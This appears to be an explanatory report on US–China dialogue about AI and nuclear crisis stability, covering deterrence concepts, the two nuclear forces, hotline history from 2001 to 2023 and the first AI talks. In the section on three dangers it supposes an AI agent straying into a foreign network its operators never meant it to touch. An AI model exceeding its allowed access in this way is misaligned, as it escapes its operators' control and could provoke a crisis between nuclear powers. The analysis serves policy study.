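# US–China talks on AI risk and crisis stability, from the first government dialogue to the Shenzhen summit

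## What crisis stability means, and what talks can do for it

Since 2023 the governments of the United States and China have talked about how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from starting or worsening a crisis between them. They most fear a crisis that ends in nuclear war. In Lima in November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and on 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Officials, military officers and scholars have also held talks at lower levels.

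Much of the vocabulary of these talks comes from the Cold War. *Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first or fears losing its forces if it waits. Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, described the underlying problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect because each side fears what the other fears, even when both reason correctly and understand their predicament. A government that does not want to attack may still do so if it thinks its rival is about to, and the rival may be about to attack for the same reason. Analysts at RAND, the think tank that published Schelling's paper, later treated a related idea, first-strike stability, as the probability that nobody launches a large nuclear first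 strike over some period, such as the next hundred years. On that view, stability is a matter of degree, and a new sensor or a telephone call can change it.

*Strategic stability* is the wider condition in which rivals have little reason to start a nuclear war or to race to build more weapons. Beijing also uses the phrase for the whole US–China relationship, so it may mean different things in Chinese and American statements.

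*Inadvertent escalation* means that a conflict grows because one side misreads the other's act, or because an act has unintended effects. The political scientist Barry Posen published a book of that name in 1991, which the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, lists among the most important works on the subject. The physicist James Acton later applied the idea to *nuclear command and control*, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Many of its satellites and communication links also serve conventional military operations. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argued that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these dual-use systems, even when they are in space or far from the fighting. An attacker trying to blind only the other side's conventional forces may therefore blind its nuclear forces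 too.

People disagree about how worrying this is, and for a long time nearly all the participants in that debate were American. Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues gave this imbalance as their reason for writing a volume of Russian and Chinese views for the Carnegie Endowment.

### The two nuclear forces

The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an estimate by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. It deploys about 1,770 of them: 400 on land-based intercontinental missiles, roughly 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases at home and about 100 as bombs in Europe. Many are ready for use at short notice; *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number of warheads on high alert worldwide at 2,100 to 2,200, nearly all of them Russian or American.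 Only the president can order their use, a power that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a policy of 1948. Washington refuses to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and reserves them for "extreme circumstances", which can include a non-nuclear attack on itself or its allies. Pentagon officials told a conference in August 2026 that a review of nuclear strategy now under way will leave this declared policy unchanged but recommend more limited nuclear options. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) takes this to mean more types of short-range, lower-yield weapon.

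*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers, with perhaps 34 at most held by operational forces, according to Kristensen and Korda. A 2019 defence white paper, quoted in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), promises that China will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever the situation, and Beijing repeated the pledge in late 2025. Outsiders doubt that the pledge would hold in every case. Chinese officials have said in private that China might use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck its nuclear forces, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. The Pentagon also sees a move towards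 "early warning counterstrike", or launching missiles before the enemy's warheads land, and cites hundreds of new silos and a growing set of early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced, because the same equipment would let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without launching first or on warning. They find little evidence that the government has departed from its pledge.

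The difference between these postures matters in a crisis because China would need time to bring its warheads and missiles together. It would do this in stages, and Kristensen and colleagues cite analysts who count six, from day-to-day readiness to the formal launch order. China's government describes a higher alert as a way to deter a nuclear attack, but officials in Washington could interpret trucks leaving a warhead store as preparation for one.

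### Three ways AI could disturb a crisis

AI could rush or corrupt the warnings and advice that leaders act on. Software that sifts radar and satellite data may raise an alarm sooner than a human crew would, which gives a president more time to think unless staff then demand a decision sooner. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that armed forces use AI mainly to support nuclear command, through maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated that it would keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, but that person could still act on a false alarm.

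Schelling described the underlying difficulty in his 1960 book *The strategy of conflict*. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but at any given level of spending, a rule that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely. AI may well help reduce both errors cheaply. But its designers have no record of real nuclear missile attacks on which to train or test it, so they can measure its false alarms far better than its misses.

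AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by making nuclear forces easier to track. Nuclear forces calm a crisis when each side knows that enough of its own would survive an attack to strike back. China gets this assurance largely by hiding launchers in tunnels across wide mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation. The United States relies on submarines, which carry more than half of its deployed warheads. AI that searches satellite images for mobile launchers, or sonar data for submarines, could weaken that assurance. It is not publicly known whether AI can find them reliably, but in a crisis a government may act on what it fears the other side can do. Beijing has some reason for this fear, because American war plans have traditionally included "damage limitation", which Liang explains as preventing an enemy's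 nuclear forces from retaliating effectively after an American first strike. According to an NBC News report that he cites, the current review plays down this task.

Missiles with several warheads already create the same pressure. Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile can destroy missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders may therefore feel pushed to launch before they lose their best weapons. A mobile launcher is vulnerable in much the same way if an enemy can track it.

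The third danger is an autonomous cyber incident that the victim mistakes for a deliberate attack. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might break into a foreign network that its operators never meant it to touch. The victim would see the intrusion but couldn't tell that nobody had ordered it, and would be more suspicious if the network carried nuclear communications. Acton already counted misinterpreted cyber espionage among the causes of inadvertent escalation, and his *Escalation through Entanglement* describes two mechanisms that fit this case. In "misinterpreted warning", a government mistakes interference with its command systems for the start of a nuclear attack. In the "damage-limitation window", it fears that it will soon lose the means to blunt such an attack and so feels it must act now.

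Timing would make this mistake more likely. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that each side will consider attacking the other's command systems early in a crisis, because cyber operations can be limited or reversible and the public does not see them. A stray agent would therefore turn up just when its victim had good reason to expect a deliberate intrusion. All of this is inferred from the behavior of human hackers, not artificial ones, and this danger is the least studied of the three.

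### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these dangers interact and what a telephone call can do about them. Suppose a state loses 100 if the enemy strikes first, 80 if it strikes first itself (because the enemy retaliates with whatever survives), and nothing if neither side strikes. If the state puts the chance of an attack at *p*, its average loss from waiting is 100 × *p*. Striking first therefore brings a smaller loss only if the state thinks an attack is more than 80% likely.

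Its warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. How much an alarm proves depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99 × *p* / (0.99 × *p* + 0.001 × (1 − *p*)).

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Threshold for striking | Does the state strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
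| Quiet times | 0.01% | about 9% | 80% | No |
| Crisis | 1% | about 91% | 80% | Yes |
| Crisis, after a reassuring call | 0.2% | about 66% | 80% | No |
| Crisis, same call, with AI tracking | 0.2% | about 66% | 50% | Yes |

In quiet times the state ignores the alarm because false alarms are much more common than attacks. In a crisis, the same alarm from the same machine leads to war because the state already considered an attack more likely. The call lowers that earlier estimate from 1% to 0.2%, which is enough to keep the state below its threshold for going to war.

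In the last row, AI tracking lets the state find more of the enemy's missiles, so it would face less retaliation and its loss from striking first is only 50. The threshold drops to 50%, and the call that prevented a strike in the previous row is no longer enough. To prevent one here, the call would have to lower the estimate to about 0.1%. The threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from waiting, so tracking by the other side also lowers it by raising the loss from waiting.

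Leaders who overrate a warning system may underestimate its false-alarm rate and so overestimate the chance that an alarm means a real attack. If the true rate is 1%, an alarm in the crisis means an even chance of attack, but a leader who trusts the official figure of 0.1% will put the chance at 91%.

Schelling's multiplier can arise with the same numbers. Suppose that in quiet times, when the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.01%, each side comes to believe that the other would strike on an alarm. Because the other side's system gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time, the total chance that it attacks is now about 0.11%, and the chance that an alarm at home signals a real attack is about 52%. If each side would strike only when it was at least 80% sure of an attack, neither would strike on an alarm, and the belief is wrong. With a threshold of 50%, both would strike, so the belief is correct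 even though neither government wants a war.

No government has figures like those in the example for its own losses, let alone its rival's. A real government can also do more than strike or do nothing. It can check the alarm, disperse its forces, or absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, which is in effect China's declared policy. Absorbing an attack is acceptable only if enough weapons would survive to retaliate, so the example best fits the most important case, a state that has begun to doubt that they would.

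### What talks can supply

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that military cooperation with a potential enemy can improve a country's own military position and does not mean giving up national defence. Talks between the United States and China can supply information, reassurance, warning of incidents and agreed rules, which affect different parts of the calculation.

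Information and reassurance from the other side can lower a government's estimate, before any alarm sounds, of the chance of an attack, but only if the government believes them. In the example, a call lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.2% only if a government that plans no attack is about five times likelier to make it than one that does. That is hard to achieve, because an attacker would also have every reason to phone and sound peaceful. Words carry more weight when the listener can check them, for instance against satellite pictures of missile bases, or when they could hurt the speaker politically at home. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to making a statement of the second kind in August 2026, when he said of the two countries' nuclear weapons that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Washington has traditionally refused Chinese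 requests to recognise that each country is vulnerable to the other, Liang notes, and he expects some in the Republican-controlled Congress to be sceptical of playing down nuclear superiority.

Warning another government about an incident can change how it interprets an alarm. In September 2024 China notified the United States, France and other countries, but not its neighbours Japan and the Philippines, before it test-fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island, according to Kristensen and colleagues. An American crew that expects a test can take that into account when it sees the missile's track on its screen. The incident channel of September 2026 applies this idea to AI. AI incidents are harder to warn about, because a government knows when it is about to test a missile but may not know that an AI agent has strayed into someone else's network.

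Agreed rules can remove some causes of alarm, for example by putting certain command systems off limits. They can also settle in advance who must tell whom about what. The United States and China have nothing comparable to New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026. Under that treaty, the two countries carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended its participation, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

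Talks can do much less to change the threshold, which depends on whose weapons would survive a first strike, and therefore on submarines, tunnels and sensors. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 article on accidental and false-alarm attacks, Schelling considered a force that can survive perhaps the most important requirement of all. Two governments could agree to restrain the technologies that threaten each other's forces, but checking a promise about missile-hunting software would be far harder than counting silos.

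### Who talks to whom

The two governments are in contact at several levels, each with its own strengths and limits. A *leader-level meeting* is a conversation between the American and Chinese presidents, in person or by telephone. The presidents matter most in a nuclear crisis because the decision to use nuclear weapons lies with them. The US president has sole authority to order nuclear use, and in China the order comes from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. But leaders have little time for detail, and the accounts that each government publishes afterwards, called *readouts*, often differ.

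Senior advisers, such as the US national security adviser and China's top foreign-policy official, prepare these meetings and can speak for their leaders at greater length and with less publicity. *Official dialogue* means scheduled talks between government delegations below the leaders. These talks let specialists work out what counts as an incident and what a message about it should contain, which nobody can do well during a crisis. Military lines connect defence ministries and commanders. They are the closest channel to the ships and aircraft whose encounters could begin a crisis, but the officers who use them need authority from above to say anything useful.

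*Unofficial dialogue* brings together scholars and former officials. Diplomats call it Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials also attend. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they can try out definitions and proposals that officials could not yet endorse.

Either government can also break off contact at most of these levels. Suspending talks on one issue to protest another, such as American arms sales to Taiwan, is called *linkage*. It can close a channel when a government thinks an attack is becoming more likely.

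## Crisis calls between Washington and Beijing before AI was on the agenda, 2001–2023

By the time AI came up in 2023, the two governments had spent 25 years setting up telephone lines for use in a crisis, but when a crisis came, China usually did not answer. The main exception came in the last months of Donald Trump's first term, when Chinese officials feared an American attack and the top American general called to say that none was coming.

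### The lines that existed

The two foreign ministers announced the first direct line, between the presidents, in April 1998, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014) dates its start to May. In January of that year, the two militaries had signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for yearly meetings on safety at sea. Both followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China test-fired missiles and the United States sent aircraft carriers. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, see this as part of a pattern in which Beijing negotiates about crisis channels after a crisis but rarely uses them during one. In 1999, a year after the presidents' line opened, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days.

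The defence line took much longer to negotiate. AFP's *US presses China to install military-to-military crisis hotline* (2005) reported that American officials were pressing for it in April 2005 and complained that China had set the idea aside before. George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, and the Pentagon announced an agreement on 29 February 2008, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his counterpart on his promotion. The two sides added video in 2015 and opened a separate hotline on cybercrime in 2016, a loose precedent for the AI incident channel.

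The defence line connects the American defence secretary to China's defence minister, who mainly handles foreign contacts and has no operational command of forces, as the Congressional Research Service explains. This weakens the line in a crisis, because the minister cannot order a ship to turn away.

### The collision off Hainan, April 2001

Shortly after 9 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The EP-3 landed at a Chinese naval airfield on the island, and China detained its crew of 24 for 11 days.

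The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, asked the Foreign Ministry for a meeting as soon as he heard about the collision, but found nobody there. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who handled the crisis in Washington, described the day in an oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections. The ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and Johnson heard later that most of the leadership had been out planting trees for Arbor Day. An assistant minister received Prueher at 7 p.m., which Johnson remembered as almost 12 hours after the collision. Beijing said the collision happened at 9:07 a.m., according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), so the gap was closer to ten hours.

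The meeting settled very little. The Chinese official said the American plane had run into the fighter, and Prueher, a former naval aviator, replied that a slower aircraft cannot overtake a faster one. The Foreign Ministry promised access to the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept the American attaché waiting until late on 3 April. Johnson concluded that the Foreign Ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the Defence Ministry.

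On 4 April Jiang left for a tour of Latin America, and Johnson says the process "virtually stopped" because the leadership had not delegated it to anyone. Vice Premier Qian Qichen, who was travelling with Jiang, was "not available" when Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to call him. Powell instead sent him a letter, which the Congressional Research Service describes as an apparent turning point, and Qian replied two days later. Bush addressed Beijing through public statements on 2, 3 and 5 April. Johnson mentions no call between the two presidents.

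The affair ended with another letter, which Prueher signed after diplomats had negotiated it line by line. As Johnson recalled it, the United States was sorry that the pilot had died and that the airfield had evidently not received the crew's distress call, but it did not apologise for the collision. The two governments announced the outcome on 11 April.

Two written exchanges thus succeeded where telephone calls had not. Writing suited a system in which only the top leaders could settle the wording, and it let each side choose terms it could defend at home. Powell had insisted from the start on calling the collision an "accident" rather than an "incident", which showed Beijing that he did not suspect a deliberate attack. But the two governments could take 11 days because the crew were unharmed and nobody expected an attack to follow, whereas a government facing a missile warning would have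 only minutes.

### The arms control talks that China would not join

In 2019 and 2020, with New START due to expire in February 2021, the first Trump administration went beyond crisis communications and asked China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits on all three countries' nuclear arsenals. China refused, and its officials argued that the two largest nuclear powers, each with more than ten times as many warheads as China, should cut theirs first. In June 2020 the American delegation set out Chinese flags at empty seats before a meeting with Russia in Vienna. The next month Fu Cong, who headed arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, said that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

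The gap between China's nuclear arsenal and those of the United States and Russia made limits hard to negotiate. Washington and Moscow would not accept a common ceiling near China's level, a ceiling near theirs would have encouraged China to build more weapons, and unequal ceilings would have made China's inferiority a treaty term. China also relied on concealment, which made inspections hard for it to accept. Freeman and McFarland cite Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing prioritizes building its ability to retaliate over reassuring others and keeps a high level of secrecy.

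### General Milley's calls, October 2020 and January 2021

In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence agencies picked up signs that Chinese officials feared the United States might be about to attack, the kind of fear Schelling had described. According to Freeman and McFarland, the officials worried about an "October surprise", a crisis that Trump would manufacture before the election of 3 November, and participants in unofficial dialogue had passed Chinese concerns on to the Pentagon.

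General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's senior military adviser, described what followed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). He said Defense Secretary Mark Esper directed him to call his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, which he did on 30 October. Eight people sat in on the call, and Milley briefed others in the government on it within half an hour. He summed up his message to Li as "We are not going to attack you."

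Beijing requested the second call on 31 December 2020. The Pentagon official responsible for Asia policy held a preliminary call on 6 January 2021, the day a mob stormed the US Capitol. Milley and Li spoke on 8 January, with eleven people attending on the American side. Milley testified that he then told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about the call, and soon afterwards briefed Christopher Miller, who had replaced Esper as acting defense secretary.

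Milley and Li had already met in Beijing in 2016, and CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) lists calls between them in December 2019 and April 2020. It is less clear whether the defence line helped. Freeman and McFarland say the October call used it, but Milley did not say in his opening statement which line he used, and the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip* describes a separate direct line between the chiefs of staff.

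Routine contact was failing at about the same time. The 2020 meeting under the maritime agreement never took place. The Americans accused China of skipping it, and the Chinese accused the Americans of trying to force a meeting without an agreed agenda. China stayed away from this scheduled discussion of unsafe encounters, but it accepted one call about a possible attack and asked for another. Freeman and McFarland infer that Beijing welcomes a call when it thinks American military action may be imminent.

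It is harder to establish whether the calls calmed anyone. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the American side, and no attack was planned, so the absence of war proves little. The Chinese request in December could mean that Li had found the first conversation useful, or that it had not removed the fear of an attack. An attacker could have given the same reassurances, but Milley's probably carried more weight because he had dealt with Li for years and Chinese forces could watch for preparations and see none. By January, they had also seen the election pass without an attack.

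### The dispute over Milley's authority

The public learned of the calls in September 2021 from *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* reported that the book called them "secret". The book quoted Milley as telling Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Senator Marco Rubio urged President Joe Biden to dismiss Milley, whom he accused of contemplating a "treasonous leak" of classified information.

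Milley gave a different version to a House committee (Schogol, 2021, *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials*). He said he had told Li that there would be no war, and that before any attack tensions would build up visibly and senior officials would be calling back and forth. He had also told Li, "I'll probably give you a call." He denied that he would ever tip off an enemy about an actual plan. Representative Vicky Hartzler still told him that he should resign.

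Read strictly, the remark is close to a promise to warn Li of an attack. Milley interpreted it as a reason not to panic, because if Li had received no call and no crisis was building, no attack was coming. Such an assurance works only if the listener believes the speaker would keep it, which is also why it alarmed members of Congress. The Pentagon did not commit to releasing a transcript, so outsiders could not check the exact words.

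Esper directly ordered the October call. The authority for the January call is less clear. Milley acknowledged that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is outside the chain of command, but said that Defense Department guidance specifically directed him to talk to the Chinese. He also testified that he had coordinated with the "staffs" of Esper and Miller before and after the calls. Earlier in the month of that testimony, Miller had said publicly that he never authorised such a call. Both statements can be true if Miller's staff knew of the call but nobody asked him to approve it.

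In his opening statement, Milley did not mention any instruction from Trump either. He said he was certain the president did not intend to attack China and that Esper had made him responsible for conveying this to the Chinese. Representative Michael Turner complained that Congress had never heard about China's fear of an attack. Milley answered that the intelligence had gone into the president's daily brief and to other senior officials.

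On the day of the second call, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also phoned Milley and asked about Trump's power to launch nuclear weapons. He assured her that a deliberate process governed any launch, and then gathered his staff to review the procedures. Milley denied that he had tried to insert himself into the chain of command. His position was difficult because he was reassuring a Chinese general about Trump's intentions while Pelosi was asking him whether Trump could be trusted.

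Trump called Milley's contact with China treasonous in a September 2023 social media post, and Biden pre-emptively pardoned Milley in January 2025. An officer in Milley's position may now want explicit written orders before calling Beijing during a transition, and those could take time to get.

### Cancelled talks and a refused call, 2022–2023

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin first spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in April 2022, more than a year after Biden took office. Pelosi visited Taiwan in early August, and China responded with missile launches and large exercises around the island. Austin and Milley called their Chinese counterparts and got no answer, according to a Politico report excerpted in Hot Air's *Pentagon chiefs’ calls to China go unanswered amid Taiwan crisis* (2022).

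On 5 August 2022, in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States: those between the regional commanders whose ships and aircraft meet at sea, the yearly policy meeting between the defence departments, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation in five civilian fields, including counternarcotics and climate change. China had called off maritime meetings before, but had never cancelled the policy talks in their 17 years, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese officials were also not answering calls on the existing telephone lines.

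China's Defence Ministry responded to the reports of unanswered calls three days later. According to CGTN's *China defends countermeasures over Pelosi's Taiwan region visit* (2022), ministry spokesman Wu Qian called the measures "completely reasonable, appropriate and proportionate" and said that Washington bore full responsibility. The cancellations came too late to stop Pelosi's visit, but they could still discourage another.

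Austin and Wei spoke again in November 2022, but the improvement did not last. After a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea, China refused Austin's request for another conversation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 4 February 2023, an American F-22 shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin immediately asked for a secure call with Wei, and China declined. Its Defence Ministry confirmed the refusal on 9 February, saying the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, as quoted by The Washington Times (2023).

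Austin requested the call after the US had shot down the balloon, so he could have explained the decision to Wei but not given him a say in it. Unlike in October 2020, Beijing had no obvious reason to fear a larger attack, and it expressed its grievance by refusing the call. The Pentagon therefore couldn't use a call to help contain the dispute, and the two governments did not restore high-level military contacts until November 2023.

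### "Seatbelts for speeders"

China's refusals are partly strategic. Many Chinese officials and analysts think that if Washington can rely on a hotline to talk its way out of a collision, it will fly and sail closer to China. They also object to rules for safe encounters, because such rules seem to accept that American forces belong there. Kurt Campbell, who has held senior Asia posts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, wrote in a 2014 article quoted by the Congressional Research Service that the United States deters by displaying its power, whereas China deters by creating doubt. He argued that familiarity between the two militaries would reduce that doubt.

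Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists also describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call might waste. Chinese officials below the top also have little authority to speak. They risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to another government before the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days.

American officials reply that the dangerous encounters will happen anyway. Randy Schriver, the Pentagon's top Asia official under Trump, said in August 2022 that if Chinese forces were operating more aggressively and closer to American ones, "we'd need these mechanisms even more". His argument has some support, since the United States continued the surveillance flights that Beijing objects to after China cancelled the talks. Withholding contact may still have made American commanders somewhat more careful, but nobody outside the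 two militaries can measure that.

Both positions could be right, because a reliable line might lead to more risky encounters while making each one less likely to grow into a war. Which effect is larger depends on how much American commanders count on a call when they plan a flight. The unanswered calls since 1999 have given them little reason to count on one.

Freeman and McFarland accept that Washington should not rely on China to answer in a crisis, but they would keep negotiating because the talks help restore relations afterwards. They also revive researcher Christian Ruhl's idea for a text-based hotline on which a lower-level official could acknowledge a message without replying to its substance. This would fit the experience of 2001, when letters succeeded after a phone call failed. The sender would at least know that someone in Beijing had read the warning.

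## The first government talks on AI: Woodside 2023 and Geneva 2024

Biden and Xi restored military contacts when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first of these talks, and did not meet on AI again before Biden left office. Scholars and former officials had been discussing military AI since 2019.

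### The unofficial dialogues

At a Tsinghua University forum in July 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled the approach in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, Brookings' president and a retired Marine general, led the American side. Their teams met in Beijing that October, in Munich in February 2020 and then online. They kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon policy chief under Biden, later led the American team. The group had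 met 11 times by January 2025.

The first rounds took up four questions: whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, what data may train them, and what rules the two countries should promote abroad. On training data, the teams considered an agreement not to corrupt the data used for each other's weapons, since a weapon trained on corrupted data might mistake a civilian target for a military one. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale of autonomy. Both teams agreed that the weapons should obey the law of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", a phrase that does not specify how much is appropriate. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that by April 2024 the teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use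 nuclear weapons.

The two sides did not trust each other, so much of the work went into finding ways to talk. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained that a country has a reason to cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident and the players cannot tell which country the weapon belongs to. When the two sides met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. They also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each side considered most dangerous.

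The teams also compiled a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report "consensus on 25 terms", although the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. "Consensus" may be too strong, since Brookings says that for the first six terms the teams compared their governments' published definitions without trying to write shared ones. The comparison is still useful. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. A ban on autonomous weapons in that sense would cover almost no real systems.

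There is some evidence that the two governments paid attention to these talks, but much less that they acted on them. Xiao and Zhu say the institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, which makes the dialogue closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2, the label its organisers use. In January 2025 Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed one of the group's conclusions, on nuclear weapons, in Lima two months earlier. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and credited the glossary for the endorsement. But Washington had already promised human control over nuclear weapons, in 2022 according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), so American officials did not need the dialogue to give them the idea. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, which had not made the same promise,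 but neither Kahl nor Forrest named a Chinese official it had persuaded.

A separate unofficial dialogue on AI held its second meeting by video in August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, chaired the American side. The Chinese participants included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington.

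### The Woodside summit, 15 November 2023

Days before Biden and Xi met, press reports suggested they would agree on much more than talks. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

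The presidents announced no such pledge. Breaking Defense had seen no sign that either country would accept a binding limit, and noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting one without Congress. An American diplomat told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks on AI* predicted the outcome more accurately, and also reported the journalist Bill Bishop's view that Beijing wanted to use a working group "to complain about tech controls".

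A promise about nuclear weapons alone looked easier to get, and Joe Wang, a former White House and State Department official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit". But the United States had just failed to get one from a friendlier group of countries. In February 2023 it had proposed a non-binding declaration on military AI that included a passage on human control over nuclear decisions. Other governments thought the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed more discussion, so American diplomats deleted the passage to win more support. China did not endorse the declaration even without that passage.

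The two governments described their agreement on AI in different terms. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirm the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. The brief report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), mentions neither risk nor safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also found the Chinese statement vaguer, and called the result "a modest deliverable". The difference, which looked minor at the time, gave American officials a mandate to discuss dangers and Chinese officials a broader one that covered anything to do with AI, including access to the technology.

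The military commitments made at Woodside did more for crisis communication. The leaders agreed to resume high-level military contacts and the three sets of military talks that China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. One of the three, the yearly policy talks, took place at the Pentagon less than two months later, on 9 January 2024.

### Preparing for Geneva

The AI talks took longer to arrange. Xiao and Zhu write that the governments agreed in January 2024 to meet in the spring. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi finalized the plan in Beijing in April.

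American officials kept expectations low. At a press briefing on 10 May, they promised only an exchange of views on technical risks, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that their "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reports that the two sides would explain how each defined "risk" and "safety", and that officials expected no joint statement. One official declined to "prejudge any specifics" when reporters asked whether nuclear weapons would be a priority, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024). The State Department was already publicly pressing China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

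The officials gave two reasons for meeting despite these limits. One compared the talks to American contacts with the Soviet Union and said communication about critical risks could make the world safer, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Another thought other countries would take American ideas about AI rules more seriously if they saw Washington engaging with China.

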